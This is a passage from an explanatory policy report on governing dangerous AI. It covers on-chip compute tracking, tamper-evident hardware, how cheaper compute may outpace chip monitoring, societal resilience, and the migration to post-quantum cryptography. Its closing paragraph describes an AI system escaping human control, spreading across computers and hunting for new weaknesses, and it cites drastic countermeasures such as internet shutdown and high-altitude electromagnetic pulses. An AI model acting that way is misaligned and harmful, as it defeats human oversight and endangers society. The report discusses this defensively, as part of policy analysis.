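These steps take years, which is the best argument for starting early. Ansari warns that developing and spreading on-chip mechanisms may take about as long as chip manufacturing stays concentrated enough to make them practical. Part of the engineering looks feasible, since one design would fit 10,000 security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, in less than 1% of an H100.

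It is less clear how secure the hardware has to be. Barnett wants monitoring that can withstand attacks by governments. Ansari thinks it is enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, as with the seals on nuclear equipment. Tamper-evident hardware would be easier to build, but it helps only if inspectors can reach the chips.

Barnett considers the drawbacks of acting now relatively small, though they would affect some people more than others. Universities and start-ups would depend more on a few cloud companies. Foreign buyers might also distrust chips that stop working when their location can't be verified, and buy from a supplier whose chips lack this feature. If enough of them did, the policy would weaken the concentration it was meant to protect.

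The measures may also arrive too late to stop dangerous training. Ansari cites an estimate that enough chips would have on-chip metering by about 2032 at the earliest. If the compute needed for an ability fell threefold each year, one that takes 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would take about 1.4 × 10^23 in 2032. Sixteen H100s could do that in eight months. If it fell tenfold each year, the ability would take only 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could do in about three days. These figures could be too pessimistic, because progress may be slower for small training runs. Still, tracking chips protects a government's options for much longer if algorithms improve slowly.

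If brain-like learning takes decades to arrive, chip tracking would still help govern the large projects that seem likely to produce the first dangerous systems.

### Preparing for dangerous abilities to spread

Resilience means making society harder to damage, no matter who has dangerous AI. It is the only approach that needs no information about a model's compute, developer or location, so brain-like efficiency would not weaken it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed a government-wide resilience strategy that covers compute, defence against biological threats, and computer security.

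The response to the cryptographic weaknesses shows how governance can adapt. Anthropic and OpenAI say the findings don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which protects data against quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Both companies now plan to switch to it in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. Hashim and colleagues report that the National Security Agency urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography. Once an organisation has switched, it no longer matters who else finds the weaknesses or how cheaply they do it.

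The same example shows the main drawback: organisations have to replace working systems before an attack happens, and any that wait remain exposed. The switch also can't protect information that an attacker has already copied in its old encrypted form. Defences against biological attack take even more preparation, and governments may never need what they have paid for.

Governments can best prepare for attacks they can predict. They would have much more trouble with an AI system that acted without human control and kept looking for new weaknesses. Barnett cites a RAND report on ways to stop such a system once it had spread to many computers. The options include shutting down the global internet and setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics on the ground. Even these might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.
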